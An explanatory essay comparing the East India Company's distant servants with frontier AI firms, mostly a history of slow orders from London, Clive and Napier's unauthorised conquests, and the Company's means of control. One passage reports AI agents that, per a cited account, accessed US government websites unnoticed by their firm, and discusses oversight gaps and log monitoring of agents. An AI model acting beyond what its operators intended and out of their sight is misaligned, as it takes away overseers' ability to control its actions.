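# Communication distance and corporate independence: the East India Company and frontier AI firms

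## What is being compared, and why does distance matter to the comparison?

The East India Company was an English trading company, chartered by Queen Elizabeth I on 31 December 1600, that later came to rule much of India. Frontier AI firms are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several writers on history, law and politics have recently compared the AI firms with the Company, arguing that private businesses are again taking on powers that normally belong to governments. Distance complicates the comparison. The Company's employees in Asia were months by sea from London and often acted long before an order could reach them, and much of their independence is usually attributed to that delay. AI firms have no such delay, since an official in Washington can telephone one and get an answer the same afternoon.

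### The Company in outline

A chartered company was a private company whose charter from a state gave it trading rights and often powers of government. Modern accounts differ on how much power the East India Company's charter of 1600 carried. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, describe it as both a licence to trade and a delegation of sovereign authority, with the power to make treaties, govern territory, administer justice and wage war. Allison Stanger, in an essay that The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* reprints in extracts, reads it much more narrowly, as allowing the Company only to set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its commercial interests. The accounts probably differ because they describe the Company's powers at different dates. The Crown issued further charters during the seventeenth century, and by Stanger's own account the Company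 had won the right to mint coins seventy-seven years after the first.

The shareholders elected a Court of Directors, twenty-four men for most of the Company's history, who ran the business from the City of London. Griffith University's *The Anarchy*, an announcement of a lecture by the historian William Dalrymple, describes their headquarters as one small office, five windows wide. The Company called all its employees in Asia servants, from clerks to the governor-general. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) describes how an early servant, Francis Day, sailed along India's south-eastern coast in the late 1630s looking for a site near the weaving districts. The settlement he helped to found became Madras.

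For a century and a half the servants mostly bought and shipped goods. Then in 1757 the Company's troops, under Robert Clive, defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at Plassey. According to a Lowy Institute review of his work, Dalrymple treats the battle as a palace coup in which Bengali bankers paid the Company more than £4 million to unseat a nawab they disliked. By 1765 the Company was collecting the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where Stanger counts roughly 20 million people. It raised the rates during the famine of 1769–70, according to NDTV's *ईस्ट इंडिया कंपनी जैसा साम्राज्य खड़ा कर रहे हैं AI दिग्गज*, a Hindi-language summary of Dalrymple's argument. Estimates of the famine's dead range from one million to ten million. The Company went bust soon afterwards, and the British government had to rescue it in 1773.

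The directors answered to the state. Parliament attached conditions to the rescue in the Regulating Act of 1773, and in 1784 it created a Board of Control, a government body with authority over the Company's political and military business. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the territories and the army.

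### Principals, agents and the oversight gap

The directors' difficulty with their servants was what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out. Delegation goes wrong when the agent wants something different from the principal and also knows more about the work, a condition called information asymmetry. If a servant paid too much for a cargo of cotton cloth, he might have been careless or taken a bribe, or a bad harvest might have raised the price. A director reading his letter in London could not easily tell which.

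Distance worsens the asymmetry, because the principal sees little beyond what the agent chooses to report. It also does harm of another kind, which would remain even if every servant were honest and wrote everything down: the principal may learn exactly what is going on and still be too late to stop it. The useful quantity here is response time, the time from an event to the arrival of an order that answers it:

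response time = time to report + time to decide + time to deliver the order

A faster ship or a telegraph cable shortens the time needed to report to the directors and to deliver their orders, but not the time they take to decide. When the total response time is longer than a Company servant needs to finish what he has begun, the directors are left with a fait accompli, a change he made without permission that is now hard to undo.

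The shortfall in control as a whole can be called the oversight gap, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines as the difference between how much oversight an activity needs and how much it gets. An actor has oversight to the extent that it understands a process and exercises informed control over it. The paper distinguishes oversight achieved from oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, staff and tools that would make oversight possible, because an organisation may have the capacity but not use it, whether to save money or through negligence. A board may likewise be able to recall a reckless governor but keep him because it likes his profits.

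Chan and colleagues had the automation of AI research in mind, and the people and institutions who ought to keep an eye on it, but the definition fits an eighteenth-century board without much strain. It also brings out something that talk of distance tends to hide. Bengal was about as far from London in 1765 as it had been in 1700. What had changed was the need for oversight, since a company that taxes 20 million people can do far more damage than one that keeps warehouses. The gap could therefore widen enormously while the voyage stayed the same length. (No one can put a number on it, then or now. Chan and colleagues track changes in the need for oversight and leave its absolute level alone, because people disagree about how much cost and delay is worth bearing for more of it.)

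### Who makes the comparison

Dalrymple, who has written four books on the Company, made the comparison in a 2026 New York Times essay. His case rests largely on the Company's hold over the people who should have restrained it. According to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, the essay says that about 40% of members of Parliament owned Company shares, around one in twenty sat on its board, and more than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point. One in twenty of the 558 members of the eighteenth-century House of Commons is about 28 people, more than the entire Court of Directors, so that figure must be a count over many years. NDTV reports a lower share from the same essay, with roughly a quarter of the Commons holding stock or drawing Company pay in the 1770s, but even that would have badly compromised Parliament as an overseer.

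Dalrymple grants that no AI firm has an army, whereas the Company had more than 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as Britain's own army. He points instead to the industry's ties with the American military, such as the US Army's decision in June 2025 to commission OpenAI's chief product officer and the technology chiefs of Palantir and Meta as lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit. He is fairly hopeful, because the British state did eventually bring the Company under control, and he thinks governments today already have the instruments to act but lack the nerve to use them. His argument does not depend on how long letters took to reach Calcutta.

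Stanger's essay, by contrast, is about time. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre where she is a faculty associate, summarises it as a claim that technology firms, and AI companies above all, are repeating colonisation at higher speed. The Company took 165 years to get from its charter to collecting taxes in Bengal, and in her view a comparable shift now takes a few quarters. A congressional inquiry needs months or years to issue subpoenas, hear witnesses and report, while a firm can deploy software overnight. Her main example, the Department of Government Efficiency, is weak. She presents it as Elon Musk's, but its staff held their powers as part of an office that the government had set up. They began with access to federal payment systems, and within weeks there were reports that they could also alter government databases. This is much better evidence of how quickly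 a government can hand over power than of a firm's ability to escape government control.

Others worry about countries that depend on foreign AI. *The Invisible Charter*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (probably for one of its workshops), argues that AI laboratories are deploying their systems in countries that cannot audit, replicate or refuse them. It argues that this technical reliance gives the laboratories the power to set norms, and that the countries eventually lose what it calls cognitive sovereignty. In its view, this repeats the Company's path from trade to rule, now "at the speed of an HTTP request rather than a sailing ship". The paper proposes fairer access to computing power, mandatory transparency about how models behave, and guarantees that a country can switch suppliers. The Week similarly complains that American and Chinese firms are carving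 out digital colonies in India.

These writers describe two different relations. *The Invisible Charter* is about a foreign firm and the country it enters, as with the Company and the nawab of Bengal. Dalrymple writes about a firm and its own state, as with the Company and Parliament. Caplan and Mateen, in *Global health suffers when corporate AI sovereigns reign*, also discuss the home state. They write that the Crown and the Company benefited from each other for more than a century, but that by the middle of the eighteenth century the Company was increasingly working against the Crown's aims. The objection from distance counts only against the second kind of comparison. A ruler in Bengal had the Company's servants nearby, and slow mail to London mattered to him only insofar as it kept London from stopping them.

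Two other works are more cautious about the comparison. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, says that the power of today's technology giants rivals the Company's role in the early nineteenth century, but concedes that they may lack the Company's economic and military weight. It treats the pace of new releases as a separate difficulty for governments. Marcuzzi and Terzi write mainly about SpaceX and mention AI only in passing, but they come closest to describing a mechanism. They argue that firms at a frontier know more about conditions there than any government does, and that a government that needs its national champion against a foreign rival has a reason to leave it alone. In their reading of the chartered companies, reform tends to follow a crisis.

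### Two links in each chain

The objection is that orders reach an AI firm at once. If the Company's servants were independent because their orders took months to arrive, then the modern case lacks the cause of the independence that made the Company so hard to govern.

The Company's directors sat in the City of London, two or three miles from Parliament, so the objection as stated is wrong to treat the Company as a single body far from London. Authority passed through two links, from Parliament to the directors and from the directors to the Company's staff overseas. An AI firm also has two links, and the work at the end of the second is increasingly done by AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps.

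| | East India Company | US frontier AI firm |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Parliament, in Westminster | Federal government, in Washington |
| The firm's leadership | Court of Directors, in the City of London | Executives and board, mostly in or near San Francisco |
| Those who carry out the work | Servants in Asia | AI agents, running in data centres |
| A message from state to leadership | Same day | At once |
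| A message from leadership to those who carry out the work | Months, by ship | At once |

The table leaves out the human staff of an AI firm, who still stand between the executives and most of what AI agents do.

The East India Company's directors were close to Parliament but far from the Company's servants overseas. This distance made the servants independent of the directors, and it made the Company independent of the state only indirectly, through the servants' independence. Parliament could summon and question a director within a day, but his information about Bengal had come by ship, and any instruction Parliament forced him to give would go back the same way.

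Much of what weakened the upper link, between the British state and the Company's directors, had nothing to do with distance. Members of Parliament who owned Company stock had an interest in its dividends. Some of the "nabobs", Company servants who came home rich, bought seats in the Commons, as Talking Points Memo recounts in its comparison with today's technology fortunes. The government also had reasons to overlook the Company's conduct, since a chartered company, as Marcuzzi and Terzi note, let a state project power cheaply and deny responsibility for it. Being close to Westminster probably helped the directors here more than it hurt them.

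So the objection is weakest when applied to the link between a government and an AI firm, which is where people most often apply it. Most of the leading American AI firms are based outside the capital, though people who raise the objection sometimes assume that AI firms sit in capital cities, where the government can watch them closely. Common Dreams places both OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, some 2,400 miles from Washington. (Google DeepMind, with its head office in London, is an exception.) In 1760 physical distance and communication distance were the same thing. The mileage hardly matters now, because a message no longer has to travel with a person.

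A government that wants to act on a firm can reach it, but it can also choose not to act. The US government recently made one decision of each kind, and neither depended on how fast a message travels. The defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, as Ramos discusses in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*. The accord that President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*.

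The objection has force at the lower link, because messages between the directors and their servants took a long time to arrive, while a firm and its AI agents communicate with almost no delay. Servants also had careers and money of their own, and could come home and buy seats in Parliament. An AI agent has no fortune to make, and when it departs from what the firm intended, the cause is its training, its instructions or somebody's interference. It also leaves records of a kind no servant left. Chan and colleagues observe that AI systems produce extensive logs, and that a firm can monitor them continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with people.

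Executives in 2026 could send instructions much faster than the East India Company's directors could in 1760. But by Görgen's account, OpenAI did not notice when its AI agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of 2026. It could have told them to stop instantly if it had known what they were doing. Response time includes both the time it takes to learn of a problem and the time it takes to deliver an instruction, and only the second had shrunk to almost nothing.

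## How long did orders from London take, and what could happen in the meantime?

For more than two centuries, letters from London to India went by sailing ship around the southern tip of Africa. The voyage to Surat, the Company's main trading post in the Mughal empire, took about half a year in the 1610s and hardly less in the 1820s. Headrick (2010), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, gives four to six months each way as the usual passage until steamers began to take over the mail in the 1830s. The other passage times in the table also come from his history of communications in British India. The right-hand column doubles them to show the shortest time in which a reply could arrive, assuming the recipient answered at once and a ship was ready to leave.

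| Date | Route | One way | There and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the 1830s | Sailing ship round Africa | 4–6 months | 8–12 months |
| 1830 | Steamer from Bombay to Suez, then across Egypt and Europe | 59 days | 118 days |
| 1850s | Regular mail steamers, with a land crossing of Egypt | 4–6 weeks | 8–12 weeks |
| 1857 | News of the Indian rebellion | 40 days | 80 days |
| 1865 | Telegraph through the Ottoman Empire (average) | 6 days 9 hours | About 13 days |
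| 1870 | Submarine cable | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| By 1900 | Submarine cable | 1–2 hours | 2–4 hours |

### Winds, queries and committees

In practice, correspondents waited much longer than the right-hand column suggests. According to Headrick, an answer in the age of sail took a year and sometimes two, partly because ships spent months in port at either end waiting for the right wind. The Indian Ocean monsoon blows from the south-west, towards India, between about June and September, and from the north-east, away from India, between about November and March. Captains therefore left England in winter or early spring and started home from Bengal around the turn of the year. A Company servant who finished a letter in August might have to keep it until December. The overland route through Syria and Mesopotamia was only slightly faster, and couriers on it risked bandits and plague.

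Steam ended most of the delays caused by waiting for wind. In 1830 the steamer *Hugh Lindsay* went from Bombay to Suez in thirty-one days, and the letters it carried reached London twenty-eight days later. By 1858 the Peninsular and Oriental company, which had won a government contract to carry the mail, was running fifty-five ships on the two legs of the route. In the 1850s the passage out and back took two or three months, but a correspondent might still wait nearly six months for an answer.

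Much of the remaining delay came from the people who had to decide. Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general, complained to the directors in 1852 that everything in the world had got faster "except the transactions of Indian business". He blamed distance, but also the number of boards and officials, and in particular London's habit of writing back for more information. Each query of that kind cost another full exchange of letters:

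response time = (1 + number of queries) × (passage home + passage out) + waits in port + time to decide

Under sail, a single query doubled the time an exchange of letters spent at sea, from 8–12 months to 16–24. Such queries may explain why historians disagree about how long a reply took. Huttenback (1962), in *British Relations with Sind 1799-1843*, says that at the beginning of the nineteenth century a reply from England to a letter from India usually took two and a half years, well above Headrick's figure. Headrick seems to have ordinary correspondents in mind. An official letter had to satisfy both the directors and, after 1784, the government's Board of Control, and either could ask for more information.

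By the 1840s, according to Huttenback, the Red Sea route had cut the wait to a year, and occasionally to three months. *Inadvertent Expansion*, a study of territory that great powers acquired through officers acting without orders, describes how a British commodore started a war with Burma on his own initiative in 1852. It puts the time London then needed to send a message and receive a reply at about four months.

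The first telegraph lines to India were useful but slow and unreliable. Clerks in several countries, few of whom knew English, had to relay each message and often garbled it. Twenty words cost £2 17s. A second line, through Russia and Persia, was even slower, averaging seventeen days. The cable of 1870 was the first to give London a quick and fairly dependable connection under British control.

### Response time and the time to act

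A delay of a year does little harm if the business in hand takes three. A servant who wanted to build a new warehouse could ask for permission and carry on buying cloth in the old one while he waited. Deposing a ruler was another matter, because it might take only a few weeks and he would be very hard to put back. A ratio captures the difference:

ratio = response time ÷ time the servant needs to make the change costly to undo

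When the ratio is below one, London can hear of a change and forbid it while it is still easy to reverse. When it is above one, the Company's servant in effect decides, because London's answer arrives after the change has become hard to reverse. The directors could send orders in advance, but they had to keep them general because they did not know what would come up.

Edmund Burke made a similar observation about the American colonies in his speech on conciliation with America, which he gave to the House of Commons in March 1775: "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution." The colonies were three thousand miles away, and a ship could usually reach them in a month or two without waiting for a monsoon. Burke added that the lack of a quick explanation on one point could be enough to defeat a whole system. Dalhousie would complain of nearly the same thing in 1852, from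 much further away.

### Clive in Bengal

Robert Clive twice transformed the Company's position in Bengal before London could answer. At the start of May 1757, the Company's committee in Calcutta agreed to join a plot against the nawab. Clive's troops won the battle of Plassey on 23 June, and within a week he had put the plotters' candidate, Mir Jafar, on the throne, about two months after the committee's decision. The news reached London early in 1758, and the directors wrote back that spring. At the usual sailing times, their letter could not have arrived before the summer, a year or more after the battle. The wait for a reply was therefore about six times as long as the affair itself.

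Orders could also be out of date by the time they arrived. In the summer of 1758, the council in Calcutta received a letter that the directors had written before they heard of Plassey. In it, the directors set up a presidency that would rotate among four men and left Clive out. The council put the plan aside and asked Clive to preside.

Clive went home in 1760 and returned as governor early in May 1765. On 12 August the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The directors in London heard eight months later, in April 1766. The passage took four to six months, and the wait for a ship and a favourable wind probably accounts for most of the rest. The directors accepted the grant in a letter of May 1766, which can hardly have reached Calcutta before September. Their response therefore took at least thirteen months, about four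 times as long as the three months or so Clive had needed to obtain the grant.

The directors had given Clive wide powers and were delighted by the prospect of the money, so accepting the grant was not disobedience. They might well have approved it had he been able to ask, but they had no say in how it worked. By the time their first letter on the subject could have arrived, the Company's servants had been collecting the taxes for a year and had come to rely on them. Clive had left the nawab's officials to run the province while the Company took the revenue. Monckton Jones (1918), in *Warren Hastings in Bengal 1772-1774*, calls this the dual system and blames it for the worst seven years in the country's history. The Company did not take over the government of Bengal until 1772.

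### The conquest of Sind

Bengal pleased London, at least at first, but Sind, the lower valley of the Indus in what is now Pakistan, did not. In 1842 Sind belonged to several branches of a ruling family whose princes held the title of amir. The president of the Board of Control had advised Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general, to be extremely careful and avoid hostilities there. Ellenborough gave the command in Sind to Sir Charles Napier, a sixty-year-old general who arrived in September 1842. *Inadvertent Expansion* quotes Napier's journal from that year: "We have no right to seize Scinde; yet we shall do so."

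In Huttenback's account, robbers looted the British mails in Upper Sind on the night of 17 December 1842. Napier blamed Mir Rustam, the elderly head of the family there, and within four days Rustam had given up his position to a younger brother, Ali Murad, whom Napier preferred. On 11 January Napier blew up a desert fort that had no garrison, and at the end of the month he began to march on Hyderabad, the capital of Lower Sind. On 12 February all but one of the amirs there signed the treaty he had been demanding. James Outram, the British commissioner in the city, wrote to Napier twice that day hoping he would halt, but Napier kept advancing. Baluchi soldiers attacked Outram's residency on 15 February, and two days later Napier beat the amirs' army at Miani.

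Sixty-two days passed between the robbery and the battle. Even in Bombay, the nearest large British base, the governor complained on 26 February of a "total want of official information from Scinde". Bombay announced Outram's arrival the next day, and the Gazette, the British government's official journal, printed the announcement on 11 April. London papers had reported the annexation by 13 May, when The Spectator quoted Ellenborough's declaration that victory had given Britain both banks of the Indus from Sukkur to the sea.

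| Date (1843) | Event | Days after Miani |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Napier wins at Miani | 0 |
| 5 March | Ellenborough declares most of Sind to be at Britain's disposal | 16 |
| 24 March | Napier wins a second battle, near Hyderabad | 35 |
| 11 April | London publishes the first official news of Miani | 53 |
| 13 May | The Spectator reports the annexation | 85 |
| 3 June | The Board of Control asks Ellenborough to avoid extending British territory | 106 |
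| Mid-July | Earliest likely arrival of that letter in India | About 150 |

Lord Ripon, the Board's new president, wrote the letter of 3 June. He wanted to "form a previous decision as to what should be done" instead of passing judgement afterwards. (Huttenback says he wrote almost three months after Miani, but it was fifteen weeks.) If his letter took forty-three days to reach Bombay, as the February announcement had in the other direction, the response time was about 150 days, or 2.4 times Napier's sixty-two.

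Ministers took fifty-three days of that total to write the letter after the first official news arrived, as long as the news had taken to reach them. They did not have the whole story in April, though, and Ripon replied only three weeks after the report in The Spectator. A faster reply would not have prevented the fighting in any case. If Napier had reported the mail robbery on the day it happened and announced that he meant to use force, his report would have reached London on 8 February at the speeds of that spring. An order to stop, written the same afternoon, would have reached Bombay on 23 March, five weeks after Miani and one day before the second battle.

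Ellenborough was much better placed. He could usually send a letter to Sind and have a reply in three weeks, and from Ferozepore, on the north-western frontier, he had received one in twelve days. His ratio for the campaign as a whole was therefore about a third, so he had time for two or three exchanges with Napier before Miani. He used them to approve what Napier was doing. Beasley's study of Napier's motives argues that Ellenborough wanted to use Napier to take Sind, but for a long time did not tell him so. If Beasley is right, *Inadvertent Expansion* is only half correct to describe the conquest as unauthorised. London had not authorised it and could not have stopped it, but the governor-general could have stopped it and seems not to have wanted to. Only five days passed between the signing of the treaty and the battle, however, which was too little time for Ellenborough to step in, even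 from Ferozepore.

Delay was only part of the problem, since dispatches could also be inaccurate or incomplete. In his dispatch of 18 February, which the Gazette printed, Napier dated the amirs' acceptance of the treaty to the 14th, although Outram had told him by letter that it was the 12th. The later date hid that Napier had kept marching after getting what he had asked for, and it made the attack on the residency look like treachery committed the morning after a solemn agreement. Ellenborough repeated the later date in his declaration of 5 March, and so London read it in May. Napier also failed to forward the notes of Outram's meetings with the amirs, in which they denied the charges against them. A copy reached the Board of Control through Bombay, and when London asked Ellenborough why he had not sent the notes, he replied that he had never heard of them.

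The British took seven years to learn that Rustam had agreed to step down on four conditions, one of which would have left him the town of Khairpur for life. Ali Murad's chief minister had intercepted the agreement and sent Napier a forgery in its place. The forgery came to light only after the minister quarrelled with Ali Murad, and a British commission confirmed it in April 1850. Faster steamers would not have helped anyone in London, Calcutta or Napier's own camp learn of it sooner.

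### Why London kept what it had not ordered

Gladstone, who joined Sir Robert Peel's cabinet in 1843, later recalled that every member had opposed annexing Sind. Peel privately called the treatment of the amirs disgraceful, yet his government kept the province. *Inadvertent Expansion* finds the same pattern in dozens of conquests by several powers and attributes it to sunk costs, political pressure at home, and prestige.

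The argument from sunk costs is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a province is worth £5 million to Britain, and that it would cost £3 million to conquer and £4 million to govern. A minister who had to approve the conquest in advance would refuse, since he would be paying £7 million for something worth £5 million. Once a general has spent the £3 million without asking, nobody can get it back, and the minister is choosing between giving up the province and holding something worth £5 million for a further £4 million. It now makes sense to keep it. The other two pressures add a cost of withdrawal. If V is the value of the province, A the cost of acquiring it, G the cost of governing it and W the cost of withdrawing, then:

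approve in advance only if V > A + G

keep afterwards if V + W > G

Any province that fails the first test and passes the second is one that London would never have ordered and will not give back.

Sunk costs alone do not explain very well why Britain kept Sind. The radical member of Parliament Joseph Hume reckoned that it cost nearly £1 million a year, tied up an army of occupation of thirteen or fourteen thousand men, and was of little commercial use. If he was even roughly right, V was smaller than G and Britain would have saved money by leaving, whatever it had already spent. But Hume opposed the annexation and had reason to put the figure high. Napier was reporting a clear surplus of £300,000, which Huttenback calls a gross misrepresentation. Ministers may have half believed Napier for a while, but the cost of withdrawal probably mattered more.

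Prestige was part of the case against withdrawing from Sind. Ellenborough told Queen Victoria in October 1843 that the British had to remain supreme in India to survive there, and that any sign of weakness would unite everyone against them. He made a more practical case to Ripon, warning that the amirs would become a rallying point if they went home and that Britain would have to fight for the country again. This was self-serving, since he was defending his own conquest, but it was not absurd. Napier had destroyed the government of Sind, so withdrawing would have meant either restoring princes with a grievance or leaving nobody in charge.

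A good deal of British opinion was against the government over Sind, although *Inadvertent Expansion* argues that the public and the political elite usually rally to their countrymen on the frontier, so that a government which disowns them looks unpatriotic. The Times attacked Ellenborough in May 1843, and the Edinburgh Review followed the next year. When the philanthropist Lord Ashley, a member of Peel's own party, moved in the Commons that the amirs should have their possessions back, Peel opposed him, and the House voted with the government by 164 to 9, with many abstentions. Huttenback attributes Peel's defence of the annexation to his situation and the plight of his party. Peel was protecting his own government's appointee, and that political pressure seems to have been enough without patriotic public support.

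The Company was less willing than the state to accept the conquest. Its directors passed a resolution that condemned Napier and called for the return of the territory. A group of shareholders submitted a motion in November 1843 calling the conquest unjust and asking for reparation, and others submitted another in January. The shareholders withdrew both motions in February 1844 under pressure from the government. So the upper link, between Parliament and the directors, was working well, and ministers used it to make the Company keep a province that its directors wanted to hand back.

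London's requests to Ellenborough meanwhile grew smaller. In June Ripon wanted a say in whether Britain took territory at all. In July he reported that people at home doubted both the justice of expelling the amirs and the wisdom of keeping the country. By December he was asking whether Ellenborough could treat the exiled amirs more generously. Gladstone recalled that the cabinet had concluded that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it".

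Governments sometimes refused territory that their agents abroad had tried to gain for them. In 1835 the British colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, gave up the Transkei in southern Africa, which his officials had claimed, because the land seemed worthless and people in Britain were revolted by how its inhabitants had been treated. The United States turned down Hawaii in 1893 after its own diplomat had helped to organise a coup there, mainly because the incoming president had no interest in it. *Inadvertent Expansion* argues that whether a government accepts such territory usually depends on the risk of a war or serious crisis with another power. Sind carried almost no such risk, because its rulers had been beaten and no other strong state had much of a stake in the lower Indus.

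Men on the frontier understood this and could act on it. When Cecil Rhodes was acquiring what became Rhodesia in 1890, he deliberately recruited young men from influential families so that London would find it harder to abandon the expedition. Napier does not seem to have planned so carefully, but he had little to fear from being disowned. The directors recalled Ellenborough in April 1844, fourteen months after Miani, officially for insubordination and for spending too much time away from Bengal. But Napier remained governor of Sind until 1847, and the British kept the territory until 1947.

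## How did London control servants it could not watch?

Clive and Napier overthrew rulers before London could answer them, but most of the Company's servants bought cloth, pepper and tea, and did it well enough for the Company to trade for more than two centuries. The directors could not watch them at work, but they could choose whom to send, give them instructions in advance, read what they wrote, and make them afraid of losing their posts or their money. From 1773 Parliament added its own controls. Some of these measures gave London better information and others only punished servants after the damage was done, but none made orders reach India faster.

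| Instrument | When it took effect | Did it tell London more about events? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and bonds | Before the servant sailed | No |
| Written instructions | Before the event | No |
| Records sent home | Months after the event | Yes |
| Permitted private trade | Throughout his service | No |
| Dismissal by London | A year or more after the event | No |
| Fines and lawsuits | After he came home | Occasionally |
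| Regulating Act, 1773 | During and after the event | Yes |
| India Act, 1784 | Before and after the event | Yes, for ministers |
| Impeachment of Warren Hastings, 1786–95 | After he came home | Yes, but years too late |

### Choosing men and instructing them

In the early seventeenth century the Company's leaders interviewed applicants and asked about their character as well as their experience. They wanted "grave, staid men" and blamed earlier troubles on "young green heads". William Methwold, who applied in 1615, had served a nine-year apprenticeship with a London merchant, including five years in Middelburg. He knew Dutch and French and could keep accounts. The Company asked around about him, hired him, and kept him for over two decades. A new servant also had to sign a bond before he sailed, usually for £100 to £500, which he would forfeit if he broke his terms.

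By the end of the eighteenth century, selection had largely turned into patronage. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, describes how the directors shared out about forty junior civil posts and 240 army cadetships a year, with a portion going to the government's Board of Control. The directors forced out one colleague for selling appointments in 1790 and another in 1799, and in 1809 a Commons committee put the price of a single civil post at £3,500. Philips thinks most directors used their patronage honestly. Their nominees usually came from families with Indian connections, which gave them a tradition of service but did little to test their ability.

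The Company's instructions covered conduct as well as trade. In 1610 it told Laurence Femell, the chief merchant on one of its early voyages, to assemble his household for prayers every morning and evening and keep it so orderly that no stranger had cause to complain. Its motives were partly commercial. A few years later it had a dozen Englishmen living in Surat without a fort, and they could trade there only because the Mughal authorities allowed it. Such instructions suited matters that did not change from year to year.

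### Government by written record

The directors depended on written reports to know what their servants were doing. The councils that ran the main settlements had to minute their consultations, including any member's dissent, and send copies home with their letters. Bowen (2009), in *Methods*, points out that these exchanges were the basis of working relationships between men who had sometimes never met. The directors accepted that their news would always be months old, but still worked hard to build a full and accurate picture.

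By 1784 the Company had an office to handle letters from its servants in India. The directors read the letters at their meetings, and clerks then summarised them. An official called the Examiner gathered the earlier papers on each subject and drafted a reply, usually paragraph by paragraph. In 1819 the Company looked outside its own staff for men who could do this well. It hired James Mill, who had just published a history of British India, and the novelist Thomas Love Peacock, who had to pass a written examination. Well over half of the directors who served between 1784 and 1834 had lived in India, so they had some idea of whether a report was plausible.

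The duty to keep records probably restrained servants somewhat. A servant who took a bribe had to write down some other reason for his decision, and a colleague who disliked him could record the bribe. But this helped London only if the writer was honest or the council was divided. *The Early Modern Colonial State in Asia* (Veevers, 2015) describes Enoch Walsh, a Bombay council member who assured the directors in 1697 that he had put aside all private interest to serve the public, but became a notorious private trader over the next three years.

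Someone in London also had to read all this paperwork. Philips counts 4,688 folio pages of dispatches sent and received in 1793, and 11,218 in 1812. In 1813 the Company's military correspondence was still two years behind. Parliament had the same difficulty when it investigated the Company in the early 1770s. The Commons' *Report from the Select Committee* states that the members ran short of time and left their inquiry unfinished.

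### The preacher from Surat

In 1617 the Company's leaders had a particularly awkward case to judge from written reports. They had wanted a preacher at Surat who would set an example to the merchants and argue with the Jesuits, and they had chosen William Lesk with unusual care, making him preach to them every Friday through the summer of 1614. He reached India in August 1615. On 8 January 1617 seven of the Company's servants at Surat drew up a list of charges against him, including drunkenness, brawling, visiting brothels and paying a prostitute with counterfeit money. Lesk promised to leave quietly, but then horsewhipped an Indian broker and went looking for Thomas Kerridge, the head of the settlement, with a blade hidden in his clothes. His colleagues wrote a second account and put him on a ship home.

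The merchants knew that nobody in London could question them, so each man signed the charges against Lesk that he could attest to. But Lesk could speak for himself. His ship reached Plymouth in late August, and he wrote to the Company's leaders from on board, describing the merchants as riotous youths who had smeared him because he reproved their sins. The signed statement did not arrive until early October. For about a month the leaders had only his letter and gossip, some of which claimed that the merchants had planted a woman on him.

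The leaders would have had to write to Surat and wait a year or more to put Lesk's story to his accusers, so they questioned Lesk instead. He denied some of the charges outright and others so feebly that, according to the minutes, he had "half confessed" them. Thomas Mitford, a merchant who had worked at Surat and had come home with the same fleet, confirmed that Lesk drank and quarrelled, though he knew of the attack on Kerridge only from a ship's officer. The leaders found against Lesk. They were probably right, but they had relied on testimony that was partly hearsay and on the weakness of Lesk's denials.

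The Company's leaders then did almost nothing to Lesk. They did not report him to the Church because they feared a scandal that would also hurt the Company. Later that month Lesk published a sermon that advertised his service with the Company, which made the prospect of a scandal even more awkward. The leaders even let him keep about £300 of goods that he had brought home against the rules, provided he paid the freight, because they thought confiscating them would put off other preachers. Distance had made the facts hard to establish, but it was not why they let him off. Kerridge and his colleagues had stopped Lesk themselves, seven months before the leaders in London heard anything about him.

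### Why a badly paid post was worth keeping

Many of the Company's servants traded privately, as Lesk did. The Company at first tried to suppress this, but later in the seventeenth century it allowed them to trade on their own account between Asian ports. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that private trade and the threat of dismissal made the Company's contracts work, even though private trade might seem to invite servants to neglect the Company's business. Salaries and the bonds that servants signed before they sailed served little purpose.

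Her argument goes against a well-known result in economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had argued in 1991 that an employer should allow outside business only when an employee's pay depends heavily on results. Otherwise he will neglect his employer's work for his own. The Company broke this rule. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004), in *Job Design and the Benefits of Private Trade*, worked from its archives and found that it paid low, flat wages to men whom it could not closely monitor. It nevertheless encouraged them to trade for themselves. (*Civil Service in India, Under The East India Company* likewise describes the pay as poor, and adds that tenure was insecure.)

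Their explanation is that a servant's private trade depended on his post. He used the Company's resources for his own business, and dismissal would cost him most of his opportunities. He therefore had a reason to do the Company's work well. In their model, a person puts effort into an employer's work up to the point where a little more would cost him as much as it brought in:

β + σ × (∂v/∂e) = cost of a little more effort

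Here β is the extra pay he gets for better results, σ is 1 if the employer allows outside trade and 0 if not, v is his income from that trade, and e is his effort on the employer's work. The term ∂v/∂e is how much his outside income rises when he works a little harder for his employer. On a flat salary, β is close to zero. If his outside income does not depend on how well he serves his employer, ∂v/∂e is zero too, and private trade only takes up his time, as Holmström and Milgrom feared. If good service protects that income, ∂v/∂e is positive and permission to trade makes him work harder.

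These invented figures illustrate the logic. A servant with ten years left in India earns £20 a year more than he could elsewhere. He could cheat the Company out of £500, with a one-in-three chance that the directors would find out and dismiss him. His expected loss from cheating is a third of what he would lose if dismissed.

| What he stands to lose | Loss if dismissed | Expected loss | Is it worth cheating for £500? |
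|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | £200 | £67 | Yes |
| Salary and a £500 bond | £700 | £233 | Yes |
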